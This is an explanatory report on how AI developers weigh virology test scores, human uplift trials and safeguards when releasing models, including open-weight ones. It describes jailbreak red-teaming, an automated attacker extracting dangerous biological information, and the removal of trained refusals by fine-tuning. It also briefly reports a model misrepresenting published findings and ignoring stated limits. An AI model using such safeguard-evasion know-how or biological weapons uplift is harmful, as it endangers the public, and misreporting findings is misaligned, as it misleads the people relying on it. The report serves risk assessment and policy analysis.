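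Suppose a novice makes a bowl on a potter's wheel, and a fine crack forms across the bottom as it dries. She may not notice the crack until the bowl has been through the kiln, and then she may photograph the bowl from the side, where the crack is invisible. She may ask why the bowl cracked without mentioning that she never pressed down the clay at the base, because she doesn't know that this matters. The model's answer may be that the kiln caused the crack, which sounds reasonable to her. Even if she gets the correct advice, which is to press the base firmly while the wheel turns, she still has to learn how hard to press.

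In a VCT question, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen a useful picture and described the experiment in the right terms. The paper on the Active Site trial suggests that this is one reason test scores may overstate how much a model helps novices. An expert can ask a precise question and judge the reply, while a novice may not know what to ask next.

Small losses at each step add up. If a model gives the right advice 52% of the time when an expert writes the question, and a novice gets through each of the five steps 80% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 17% of the time (0.52 × 0.8⁵). Five independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 61%, so persistence could make up for much of the loss. But real attempts are not independent, because a novice who never checks for a particular fault will miss it every time.

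Participants in the laboratory seem to have had particular trouble recognising wrong answers. Joe Torres, another senior researcher on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, says more generally in the same article that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

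The desk study supports her. Most participants with models tried to check the models' answers, yet those who reported being 100% confident in their final answer were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake that would lose one question on a test could waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

### Is physical skill the real barrier?

Some sceptics about AI and biological weapons think that novices fail mainly because they lack physical skill, which neither a multiple-choice test nor a written plan can measure. If they are right, even a perfect VCT score would be weak evidence that a model would help a novice.

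Epoch AI responded to this objection in June 2025, before the laboratory trial. It argued that expert virologists do not seem to consider a lack of physical skill a much bigger barrier to making a virus than the other barriers. It also pointed out that some tacit knowledge is not physical, so a high score on a written test should still be some evidence that a model would help a novice.

This reply relies on what experts tend to emphasise, which is fairly weak evidence. Epoch AI accepted that fully answering the sceptics would probably require physical trials. The Active Site trial now provides some evidence, which does not fit the idea that physical skill is the main barrier. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded.

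Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA. Many of their difficulties began before they handled anything, when they had to work out which DNA fragments and materials to request. The models frequently suggested the wrong ones. People with models submitted their first requests sooner than the internet-only group, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the correct materials.

Researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found evidence for the same conclusion. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

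The cause of the failures matters because models have improved since the trial. Better models could help novices much more if the main problem was bad advice, but would change little if it was physical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. In their illustration, a 2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model recommends the right ones. Torres likewise thinks that newer models are less likely to invent plausible but faulty sequences.

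The trial's result may therefore understate how much current models can help novices. But better advice does not guarantee success in the laboratory. Fewer than one participant in five produced the harmless virus, and practical difficulties may have stopped many of the others. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, which could show how much the newer models help in practice.

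The errors in DNA assembly also show the effect of leaving general molecular biology out of the VCT. o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on the VCT when the trial began, but that didn't guarantee good advice on DNA assembly, which most novices failed. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test is closer to that task, and novices with models still scored 25.3% to 32.5% below experts on it in the desk study.

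Other sceptics emphasise access to equipment, which the trial did not test because Active Site provided a working laboratory. Epoch AI notes that providing a laboratory could make a wet-lab trial overstate how much a model helps someone starting from nothing. But short trials could also understate the help, because a real attacker might have more time and stronger motivation. Active Site barred participants from studying the tasks outside their four-hour sessions.

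### What have developers' own trials found?

Developers have mostly tested whether models help people write plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

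The results of that trial are hard to interpret. Epoch AI points out that the internet group scored 25% and that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. Taken literally, that threshold would have required the group with Claude to score 125%. Anthropic did not publish the full marking scheme, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a score was possible.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a more informative trial of Claude Mythos Preview, although the participants were PhD-level biologists. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each one for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

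The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than 6 biologists who had only the internet. Opus 4.6 scores 48.3% on the VCT and Mythos Preview 57.4%, so the model with the higher score also gave more help. Two models are too few to establish a general relationship, especially with such small groups.

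A participant can make fewer critical failures without being much more likely to succeed, because the procedure has to avoid all of them. Participants who averaged 4.3 critical failures avoided about 76% of the 18. If the failures were independent, someone with a 76% chance of avoiding each one would avoid all 18 less than 1% of the time. Anthropic regards an average below 1.8 as notable, but under the same assumption, someone averaging 1.8 would avoid all 18 only about 15% of the time. Nobody in the trial produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

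Mythos Preview working alone did about as well as the biologists using it, averaging 4.0 critical failures across five attempts. As in the desk study, adding a person did not clearly improve on the model's own work, even though these people had relevant training.

Trained people should still be better able than novices to use a model's advice, because they can ask better questions and catch more mistakes. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might be more likely to benefit. In Anthropic's separate red-teaming sessions, however, several experts thought that Mythos Preview was most helpful in the areas that the user knew least about. One expert cautioned that this impression might be misleading, because people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field.

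Anthropic later judged that a more capable model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards. These actors can hire people with laboratory skills, so they face fewer of the obstacles that stopped the novices in the Active Site trial.

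## How do developers use the scores when they decide on a release?

In 2026 Anthropic and Reflection AI each had a new model that scored more than twice as high as expert virologists on VCT questions. Anthropic offers its model, Claude Opus 5, only as a service, with filters that screen conversations for weapons content. Reflection released the weights of its model, Beam. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and alter it. Neither developer treated the VCT score as decisive for release, and they differed mainly in what they compared their models with.

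### Anthropic and the 0.221 mark

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for its CB-1 tests. It calls a VCT score "notable" if it reaches 0.221, the expert average, and a score on the two long virology tasks notable if it is above 0.80. On the DNA test, Anthropic has a low level of concern if the model gets past at least one screening method for all ten target pathogens, and a high level if it gets past every screening method for at least one pathogen.

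Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the VCT and 0.802 and 0.872 on the virology tasks, and it succeeded for seven of the ten pathogens on the DNA test. It passed three marks, one of them very narrowly, and missed the fourth. Anthropic gives no rule for combining these results and didn't need one for its CB-1 decision. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, that it already treated that way. Anthropic adds that once the necessary safeguards exist, it matters less whether a model has actually crossed the threshold.

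A different VCT score would probably not have changed Anthropic's decision. If Opus 5 had scored 0.45, as Claude Sonnet 5 did, or 0.75, it would still have passed the mark and been more capable overall than Sonnet 4.6. A score of 0.15 would have been so odd that Anthropic would presumably have looked for refusals or a software fault before it considered removing any safeguards.

Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the VCT, 0.59 against 0.56, but Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model for this kind of work. Anthropic relied on the evidence for that judgement when it concluded that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

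Opus 5 had passed Anthropic's thresholds on both CB-2 tests. In one, it designed RNA sequences from a small set of measurements and did better than three-quarters of 57 participants recruited from the top of the relevant US job market. Anthropic considers passing such tests a necessary but insufficient sign of danger, and it gave more weight to a small experiment that tested whether models could run a whole project. The models had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Opus 5 tried twice. In one attempt, it gave up on distinguishing between the two proteins and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing.

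Three runs are very little evidence for such an important decision, and the two by Opus 5 used an early snapshot. Those two failed for the same reason, which makes them more convincing than two unrelated bad results. In both, as in several other tasks, the model spent hours building and repairing elaborate checks of its own work. But this weakness may be easier to fix than a lack of biological knowledge. A user could perhaps tell the model to stop checking, or a later snapshot might not behave this way.

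For CB-1, Anthropic's decision brought five kinds of protection:

- classifiers that screen conversations in real time
- controls on who can get an exemption from them
- a bug bounty and threat intelligence
- ways to respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- security against theft of the weights

Anthropic believes that these make the catastrophic risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible".

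### Where the precaution began

Anthropic first applied protections of this kind, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out the danger. The threshold it used then had nearly the same wording as CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without these protections. By 2026, it was treating a Sonnet model as having CB-1 capabilities too.

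Passing the expert average of 22.1% on the VCT can't have triggered the change, because at least one earlier model also passed it. SecureBio measured 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released seven months before Opus 4, though Anthropic may not have known that score at the time. Instead, Anthropic's overall confidence changed in 2025 as scores on several tests rose together.

Anthropic applied the same precaution to later models. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, it only had to show that each model was at least as capable as one that already had the protections, not that it was dangerous. This is a cautious way to handle uncertainty, but it means the VCT has little effect on the decision. The test once helped to rule out danger, which it can't do when every new model passes it by a wide margin.

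Anthropic acknowledges this problem in another part of its risk assessment. It previously relied on a set of research tasks to rule out that a model could greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two of these tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on the results, though it still publishes them for comparison. It has made no such statement about the VCT, though the score of 0.59 seems to have had much the same role in the CB-1 decision.

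### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

OpenAI took a similar precaution two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. That level means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this but was acting out of caution, and it turned on the safeguards for that level.

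SecureBio has since run the VCT on pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. As at Anthropic, the scores came after the developer had taken its precaution, so they were more likely to confirm it than to change it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets tiers for four kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, and makes deciding whether a risk is acceptable a separate step. This is sensible because a capable model with good safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one without them.

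Google DeepMind sets an early warning threshold below the level of capability it considers critical. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached this threshold for CBRN risk. An early warning gives the developer time to study the model further and prepare safeguards. This avoids some of the difficulty Anthropic had with Opus 4, when it had to act before it knew whether the model had crossed its own capability threshold.

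SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used a different kind of criterion in its 2025 risk framework: a system could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The framework listed the VCT among its capability tests, but under this rule a high VCT score alone would not prevent release. Grok 4.6's VCT score was measured without its production safeguards, so it indicates how much capability those safeguards need to restrict, but not whether they do so.

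All four companies can keep adjusting their safeguards after release, because they control the computers on which most people use their models.

### Reflection and the models already available

Beam handles only text, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), so Reflection ran only the text-only subset of VCT-V2. On that subset, Beam scored 52%, more than twice the experts' 21.1%.

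Reflection assessed the model under its own Open Safety Framework, which is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release would add to what already exists. A model rates as "Limited" if, compared with similar open-weight models, it doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats people face. Under this definition, beating human experts doesn't count against a model if other open-weight models beat them too.

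They do. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), all 13 open models in the comparison scored above the expert reference of 31%, with results from 48.3% to 61%. Reflection's case therefore depends on where Beam stands among the 13:

| Test | Beam | Rank among 13 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 61% | 1st | 61% |
| VCT-V2, text-only subset | 52% | tied 3rd | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% |
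| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% |
| Designing DNA fragments (AI agent) | 82.1% | 11th | 100% |
| Evading DNA screening (AI agent) | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% |

Beam's first place on the HPCT is weak evidence against the claim that it adds nothing, because its lead is tiny. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and the top five models are within one percentage point of each other. The test has 100 questions, so the margin of error on Beam's score is almost 10 points. The results fit Reflection's description of Beam as within the range of existing models, and Beam ranks nearer the bottom of that range when it has to act as an agent. Its results on agent tasks are uneven, though. On evading DNA screening, it rises from 11th to fifth if only the best of three attempts counts, which is relevant because a patient attacker could make three attempts.

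*Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a trial in which 20 people with no scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. An expert marked the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, and without that person the group's average falls to about 1.1.

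Reflection concludes that neither model gives material help to novices. The many scores of zero support this to some extent, at least for five hours of planning. But one non-zero score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of non-zero scores anywhere from almost nothing to about 45%. The trial also had no group without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi but couldn't measure how much either adds to an internet search.

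The people using Beam may also have done worse because it refused to help them, which would further weaken the comparison between the two models. In a separate test of 398 high-risk biological requests, Beam gave the expected refusal 64.6% of the time, while ten of the other 12 models, including Kimi K3, did so at most 35.9% of the time. If refusals did lower the scores of Beam's users, those scores reflect its safety training, which someone with the weights can remove.

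Outside companies tested how well that training holds up against attacks. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker that tried up to 200 times in each scenario to extract dangerous information. It succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios. Reflection also paid two other companies for 1,500 hours of red-teaming, covering 13 kinds of harm, and used failures from earlier rounds to improve the model.

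Reflection concluded overall that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". It also considered the practical barriers to misuse that lie outside any model. It rated chemical weapons risk as Limited on similar grounds.

Reflection released the weights on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The technical report is dated November 2026. If it came out then, other researchers could check the reasoning behind the release only after the decision had become irreversible.

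### Why open weights change the stakes

Hendrycks, Henderson and colleagues name three features that make the risks of open-weight models hard to manage: people can modify the models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Each feature removes something Anthropic relies on for Opus 5. Anthropic's classifiers and access controls work because conversations pass through computers that it or its partners run, and its bug bounty is useful because Anthropic can fix the problems people find. These safeguards would not protect a copy of the model on someone else's machine.

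Further training on a modest number of examples can remove the refusals that a developer trained into an open-weight model. Researchers have also found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement by another AI developer, cites these findings and concludes that refusal can't serve as a lasting safeguard for an open-weight release.

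Mistakes in testing are also harder to correct when a model's weights are public. Suppose a developer learns a month after release that its model is far better than expected at diagnosing failed experiments from photographs. The developer can restrict such requests that day if the model runs as a service. With public weights, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. A test used to rule out dangerous capabilities therefore has to be more reliable for an open model, because wrongly concluding that the model is safe can do more harm.

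Openness also has benefits, including some for safety. Reflection points out that outside researchers can inspect and stress-test a model if they have its weights. Much of what people know about how shallow refusals are came from this kind of research. Open models also spread control of the technology beyond a few companies, which Reflection and Thinking Machines each give as a main reason for releasing theirs.

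Developers have options between full release and no release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on the context of the release. Thinking Machines describes one possible sequence that starts with a small group of users, moves to monitored public access, and ends with open weights. Before releasing the weights, a developer can let customers train the model further on the developer's own computers, where the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence a model needs to move from one stage to the next, so the role a VCT score would play is unclear.

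### Testing an open model without its refusals

Developers can account for removable safeguards by removing them before release and testing the model without them. Thinking Machines did this for its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, by training versions to comply with harmful requests and running them on its tests of dangerous capabilities. The company reported that these versions gave no help with CBRN or cyber tasks beyond what existing open models offer. Four outside organisations also tested the models, one of which covered CBRN and cyber risks.

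Unlike Beam, the Inkling models accept images. Thinking Machines considered whether this would make harmful capabilities easier to use and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. The statement includes no scores, so readers cannot check the comparison.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing to help. This is a harder test than only removing refusals, because it imitates an attacker who also adds skill to the model. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High level. It might have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but OpenAI didn't consider the advance substantial, and the finding contributed to its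 decision to release the weights.

The biological weapons section of Beam's report describes no test of either kind, although Reflection recommends the model as a base for further training. The omission probably matters little for the knowledge tests, because Beam refused only 4.9% of the questions on World-Class Biology, and leaving those out raises its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. The omission matters more for the trial with novices, where refusals could explain the result.

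Meta released the weights of Code World Model after judging that it posed no risks beyond those already present. The model had the lowest score of the four open models that Meta tested on the VCT's text-only questions. A low score relative to available models strongly supports Meta's conclusion, even if it is slightly above the expert average.

These comparisons build on one another because each release can become a reference point for later ones. Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling by comparing it with the open models of the time. Reflection then compared Beam with 12 models, including an Inkling model that scored 55.5% on the text-only subset of VCT-V2, 3.5 points above Beam. Anthropic uses precedent in the opposite direction, treating each model with safeguards as a reason to apply them to the next one. In both cases, comparison with human experts now plays little part in the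 decision.

The table compares four of these decisions.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Beam | Inkling | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions used | Full set with images | Text-only subset of VCT-V2 | Not stated | Text-only subset of first version |
| Score | 59% | 52% | Not published by its developer | 23.8% |
| Main reference point | Earlier Claude models | Other open models | Other open models | Other open models |
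| Other evidence | Virology and DNA tasks, sequence design, a protein-design project | Other biology tests, a 20-person planning trial, outside red-teaming | Outside testing, versions trained to comply | Other biology and chemistry tests |
| Decision | Treat as CB-1 but not CB-2 | "Limited" risk, release weights | No material added risk, release weights | No added risk, release weights |
| Main safeguards | Classifiers, access controls, weight security | Trained refusals | Trained refusals | None that a user could not remove |

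### What developers have to disclose

An outsider who knows a model's VCT score usually can't work out what its developer will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, found the commitments too vague to let anyone predict a company's decisions or even check afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54% on the review's scale, three times the median.

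Law and regulation now require some openness about the process. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those who sign the code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk before putting the model on the market. They must explain in the report how they assessed the risks, including those from chemical and biological weapons, and why they consider the risks acceptable.

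The evaluation organisation METR (2025) drew mainly on this chapter for an example framework that developers can adapt. The framework calls for evaluations that meet scientific standards of validity and reproducibility, use the best available methods to avoid underestimating a model, and leave a margin of safety. For the VCT, this would presumably mean testing a version of the model that does not refuse to answer, including the image questions if the model accepts images, and acting before the score reaches an alarming level. The public may see much less than the AI Office does, since developers in METR's example publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "as necessary".

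California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. Those risks include expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons. Developers may withhold details to protect trade secrets or public safety, which is reasonable for a test whose questions lose their value once they leak.

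Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that covers both the California law and the EU code. Neither the law nor the code requires the VCT or sets a passing score, and a developer could probably satisfy the California law with a summary that omits much of what a reader needs to interpret a score. Developers differ in how much of this detail they report. Reflection states which release of the VCT it used, how many questions it asked, how many times it ran them and how it counted refusals. For Opus 5, Anthropic gives the score and the expert average, and refers readers to its earlier system cards for details of the test.

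## How much should a score count in a release decision?

A low VCT score should count heavily in favour of release if the developer tested the model properly, but a high score should count much less as evidence of danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be.

The numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier example of 100 models, there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a dangerous model passes the test 95% of the time. This time, a harmless model passes only 30% of the time instead of 60%. The chance that the model is dangerous after each result is:

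P(dangerous | pass) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 44%

P(dangerous | fail) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.01 / 0.57 ≈ 2%

A pass roughly doubles the probability that the model is dangerous, though it is still more likely to be harmless. A fail cuts that probability to less than a tenth of what it was before the test.

If the developer tested a version that refuses some questions, or left out the pictures, a dangerous model might pass only 60% of the time. A fail would then leave a 12.5% chance that the model is dangerous, about seven times the earlier figure.

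### When every model passes

As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. The table keeps the other invented numbers the same and changes only that share.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Share of all models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 2% | 57% |
| 60% | 28% | 3% | 33% |
| 80% | 23% | 6% | 17% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

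In the last row, the test has become saturated. Harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, so the developer learns nothing about a model's danger from either a pass or a fail.

A test can stop affecting decisions before it reaches that point. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 20, and safeguards prevent that whole loss. Safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. In the first two rows, a fail brings the chance below 5%, so the developer could do without them. In the third row, a fail leaves it at 6%, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. A real catastrophe could be far more than 20 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, so one reassuring test would seldom justify leaving them out.

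People use "saturated" in two senses. Anthropic called the VCT saturated in 2025 because Claude had passed the expert average. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the word for tests on which models get near-perfect scores. The VCT is not saturated in that sense, because recent models score between 45% and 67%. But they all score far above the expert average of 22.1%, so a pass mark set at that average no longer separates them.

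A higher pass mark, such as 65%, would separate models again, but nobody has shown that dangerous models score above 65%. If only 60% of dangerous models passed, along with 30% of harmless ones, a pass would raise the chance of danger to 33% and a fail would lower it to 12.5%. The test would then distinguish between models but be much less useful for ruling out danger.

### Epoch AI's review and what has changed since

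In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biorisk evaluations of eight developers. Most of the publicly described question sets were saturated, with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as the main exception. Epoch AI considered low scores a good sign that a model added little risk, but called high scores "highly ambiguous".

Most of the other evaluations were too opaque to judge. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual test, and four of the eight developers had not disclosed whether they had run any biorisk evaluations. Developers withheld some details for fear of helping attackers, but they also left out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores. Readers had to trust companies that might have an incentive to test too little, because finding a danger brings extra work and delay.

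Epoch AI concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precautions were largely justified. These conclusions are compatible. In the invented example, the chance of danger is still 20% after an uninformative test, which is more than enough to justify safeguards.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed:

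- **Comparisons between developers.** Epoch AI found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model performed on another's tests, except on saturated ones. SecureBio now publishes scores for models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures.
- **Disclosure.** xAI, now SpaceXAI, was one of the four silent developers. It now reports VCT scores.
- **Laboratory evidence.** Active Site has published its trial with novices, though the result was inconclusive.
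- **Harder tests.** SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with PhD biologists. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity.
- **Records of misuse.** In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, WDBO reported. This is evidence that some people try, but not that the model would have made them succeed.

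Harder tests can have problems too. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening test from future system cards because it increasingly doubts that high-scoring designs would work biologically. The grading may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would fail.

### Should beating the experts trigger safeguards?

A rule that adds safeguards once a model passes the expert score is simple. The developer can apply it before every release, and an outsider with the same questions can check the result. Although Epoch AI is generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice tests, it gave special weight to models beating experts on the VCT because the test is difficult and targets tacit knowledge.

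A shared rule could also reduce competitive pressure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that if one company uses a weaker or less verifiable trigger for its safeguards, others face pressure to do the same. They want common minimum thresholds but don't propose a number for biology because they consider the evidence too thin. Tests such as the VCT mostly cover planning and the parts of laboratory work that depend on information. There is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with several later steps, which could have the worst consequences.

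The missing steps matter because the chances of completing each step multiply. If a project has three steps with success rates of 20%, 10% and 10%, it succeeds 0.2% of the time. If a model raises the first rate to 80%, that becomes 0.8%. Anterola and colleagues point out that even large gains on informational steps may not raise the overall chance much while the physical steps remain very hard. But the chance in this example has quadrupled, which could matter a great deal if many people try or if one success would be catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues also warn that an attacker may have several ways to complete some steps, so treating each step as a single barrier can make success look less likely than it is.

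If the rule is too strict, developers will restrict models that pose little danger. Under such a rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have triggered safeguards in February 2024, 15 months before Anthropic introduced its own, and researchers would have lost some help with legitimate work. Meta's Code World Model scored 23.8% on the text-only questions, so Meta might have had to withhold the model's weights even though stronger models were already available.

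The rule could also be too lenient, because a model doesn't have to beat an expert to help a novice. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the VCT, so a model that scored 15% would get about three times as many answers right as they did without triggering any safeguards. The expert score is therefore a questionable threshold for ruling out danger, and exceeding it is far from proof that a model is dangerous.

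### Should developers wait for evidence of uplift?

Others would give little weight to knowledge tests and base decisions on studies of what people can do with a model. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, object that existing tests check almost exclusively for right answers rather than uplift. They add that the tests ignore differences between attackers and that important parts of an attack are not strictly biological.

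Their alternative uses 1,010 open-ended prompts, meant to cover help that ordinary search tools could not provide. In a pilot, 15 specialists in biology, biosecurity and covert operations rated a model's answers for accuracy and completeness. They also estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each answer rather than look elsewhere. This comes closer to measuring uplift than a multiple-choice score does, but it relies on experts to guess how users would behave. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on which biological requests models should refuse, notes that studies of real users test the threat models directly.

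A trial can easily miss a real effect. The Active Site trial, for example, had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a dangerous model doubles the odds, and a harmless one produces a false alarm 5% of the time. If the model initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a positive result would raise that to 64%, but a negative one would lower it only to about 14%. A small trial is therefore better at ruling danger in than at ruling it out, while the knowledge test in the first example is better at ruling it out.

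Trials are also slow. Developers already had newer models when Active Site published its results. If a developer releases each model before the trial results arrive, people may misuse a dangerous one in the meantime, but holding every model until then delays the benefits of many harmless ones.

Epoch AI suggests running in-depth studies at regular intervals, such as every six months, rather than for every release. Between studies, a developer could use knowledge tests to check whether a new model is much more capable than the last one studied.

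Developers would also need to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes thresholds that refer to "material uplift" without defining "material". Under such a threshold, two people could accept the same trial result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### Should only the added risk count?

Reflection, Meta and Thinking Machines justified their open releases by comparing their models with those already available. The best argument for this approach is that withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download an equally capable one. The approach also avoids penalising a developer for a risk that other companies have already created.

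Small increases can be dangerous because they add up. Suppose each new open model scores 3 percentage points higher than the last, and each developer calls the difference immaterial. After ten releases, the best score has risen by 30 points without any developer reporting a material increase.

A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI defines "High" biological capability by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, as Anterola and colleagues record. Measured from that baseline, all ten small increases would count. But a model could look dangerous by that standard even when blocking its release would make no difference, because equally capable models are already public.

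Developers should report both comparisons. The comparison with 2021 helps show how much more dangerous AI has made the world, and the comparison with current models helps show whether withholding this model would reduce the danger. The current models must be ones an attacker could use in the same way. For example, Claude Opus 5 behind Anthropic's filters is a poor comparison for an open model whose refusals anyone can remove.

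A high score is a good enough reason to add safeguards to a model offered only as a service, because the developer can relax them if later evidence is reassuring. An open model can't be withdrawn once it is released, so a high score should ideally lead to an uplift study before release.

### Why three passes are not three separate warnings

The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the VCT and on two related text-only tests, the MBCT and the HPCT. Because the tests are related, these results should not be counted as three separate pieces of evidence. With the numbers from the first example, one pass raises the chance of danger from 20% to 44%, and three passes would raise it to 89% if they were independent.

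The tests are not independent, because SecureBio modelled the other two on the VCT. A harmless model that passes one because it has learned a great deal of biology will probably pass the others for the same reason.

Suppose 80% of the harmless models that pass the first test also pass the second, and 90% of those pass the third, while every dangerous model that passes the first also passes the other two. A model that passes all three would then have about a 52% chance of being dangerous, only 8 percentage points higher than after the first pass.

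The dashboard Cai presented fits this explanation, because frontier models' scores were rising on all the biology tests it showed. General improvements in AI probably explain much of the rise. Mueller and Donoughe are still right that each test covers a distinct part of the relevant knowledge, so a developer can learn something from the HPCT about pathogens that the VCT leaves out. But all three tests could, for the same reasons, overestimate how much a model would help a novice.

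A different kind of evidence would add more. If the model passed one knowledge test and then showed uplift in a trial like the one described earlier, the chance that it is dangerous would rise from 44% to about 85%, assuming the two methods' errors tend to be unrelated. Similarly, three low scores are little more reassuring than one if the model got all of them by refusing to answer.

### A dispute over how to weigh the evidence

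In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, even though the model had passed the marks Anthropic set on both automated tests for that threshold. The VCT is not one of the CB-2 tests, but Anthropic faced a similar problem in deciding how much the scores should count.

Anthropic gave more weight to red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and sometimes misrepresented published findings. It also drew up plans that ignored stated limits, such as available laboratory space and staff.

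The results of another exercise were more concerning. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those two scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

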